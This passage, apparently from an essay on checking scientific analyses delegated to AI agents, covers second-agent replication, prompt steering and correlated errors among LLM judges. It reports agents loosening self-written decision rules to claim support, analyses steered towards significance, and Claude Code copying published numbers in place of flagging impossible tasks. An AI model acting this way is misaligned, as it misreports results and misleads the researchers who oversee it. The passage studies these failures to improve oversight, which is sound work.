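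Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, and none of those 11 runs found any. Under pressure, only eight plans contained such a rule. The paper's counts imply that at least six of those eight runs still reported support, and in some of them the agent had loosened the rule. A rule the agent writes for itself is therefore a weak safeguard, so a human has to write the rule and check that the conclusion follows from it.

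### A second agent or person

In the last check, another person or agent carries out the same protocol from the beginning, without seeing the first agent's code. This is the most thorough check and the most expensive. Kohler and colleagues point out that even hundreds of trained researchers working together can check only a negligible share of the published literature this way. A second agent costs far less, but its results can be hard to interpret.

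Two competent analysts may disagree without either having made a mistake. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets. They fixed the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but let the agents decide how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use. On a question about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among the analyses that passed an audit.

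Human analysts also disagree. In a 2018 project, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 found significant evidence that they do. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared the teams' reports with analyses by AI agents, and counted 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agents' as a "yes". The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly. Several agents could therefore agree closely because they share habits, even when a wider range of reasonable analyses would give a less certain answer.

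A more detailed protocol reduces disagreement between agents. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the football project, the estimates clustered around that team's result. So if two agents disagree, the researcher can compare their choices, find the one that caused the different results and specify it in the protocol. Somebody who doesn't know which choice leads to which result should make that decision, so that it isn't biased towards a preferred answer.

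No list of choices will be complete, though. In *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the agents' analyses didn't fit the categories the researchers had prepared. At least one of those choices changed the conclusion.

The instructions also affect the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who can't find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues tested the second problem by giving their agents five sets of instructions, ranging from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement to search for significance. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. As in the immigration study, stating an expectation had much less effect than telling the agents to look for support.

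Bertran and colleagues' automated auditor rejected over half of the analyses by agents seeking confirmation, compared with less than a quarter of the others. This narrowed the gap between the two groups but didn't close it, so some analyses that passed the audit had still been steered towards a conclusion. Anyone who can generate hundreds of defensible analyses and choose which one to publish has much the same power as Cooper and colleagues' demon. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full range of results and the exact prompts.

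The second agent shouldn't know the first agent's result. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 221 results from 54 papers to reproduce with the original code and data. Claude Code succeeded on 93% and Codex on 62%. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents recognised all ten.

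When the researchers added the published papers, Claude Code's overall score rose by a point, but it recognised only 63% of the impossible tasks. For the ones it missed, it tended to take the expected number from the paper. Codex's recognition rate fell to 90%. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the researcher can guard against this with no extra effort by giving the second agent the protocol and the data and withholding the reported result until it has finished.

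### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second agent built on the same model as the first may misread the protocol in the same way. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation *ρ*, the probability is

0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8

With *ρ* = 0.5, both miss 12% of faults, three times as many. With *ρ* = 1, the second checker adds nothing.

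Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten language models that judged other models' answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, and the ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

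As *n* grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges with these shared errors would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Checking results with a different model helps, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also share more errors, which suggests that the best available checker may be one of the least independent. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even identical settings can produce different analyses, and it recommends repeating an analysis many times with models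 from at least two providers. Repeating it with only one model averages out random variation but doesn't remove that model's habitual mistakes.

Using a different type of checker doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated judge called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unclear criteria. If unclear criteria are the cause, a human checker might make the same mistakes, and the protocol needs rewriting.

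Even a harsh review can miss an important fault when the same model wrote the paper, because the reviewer and writer may share mistakes. This is a separate problem from favouritism. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each agent reviewed its own papers and the others'. Kimi Code gave its own papers its lowest average score, 5.0, but was still the most generous reviewer. Codex was the strictest and the only one to prefer its own papers to Claude Code's, by 3.9 to 2.9. That might be bias, but Codex's papers also had by far the fewest mismatches with their files.

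Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For delegated experiments, a researcher could plant 20 faults in copies of old runs, such as a wrong data split, an ignored setting or an invented score, and ask each checker to find them. Suppose two checkers miss six faults each. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss the same five, the second checker found only one fault that the first missed, and the researcher knows which kinds of fault a person still has to look for.
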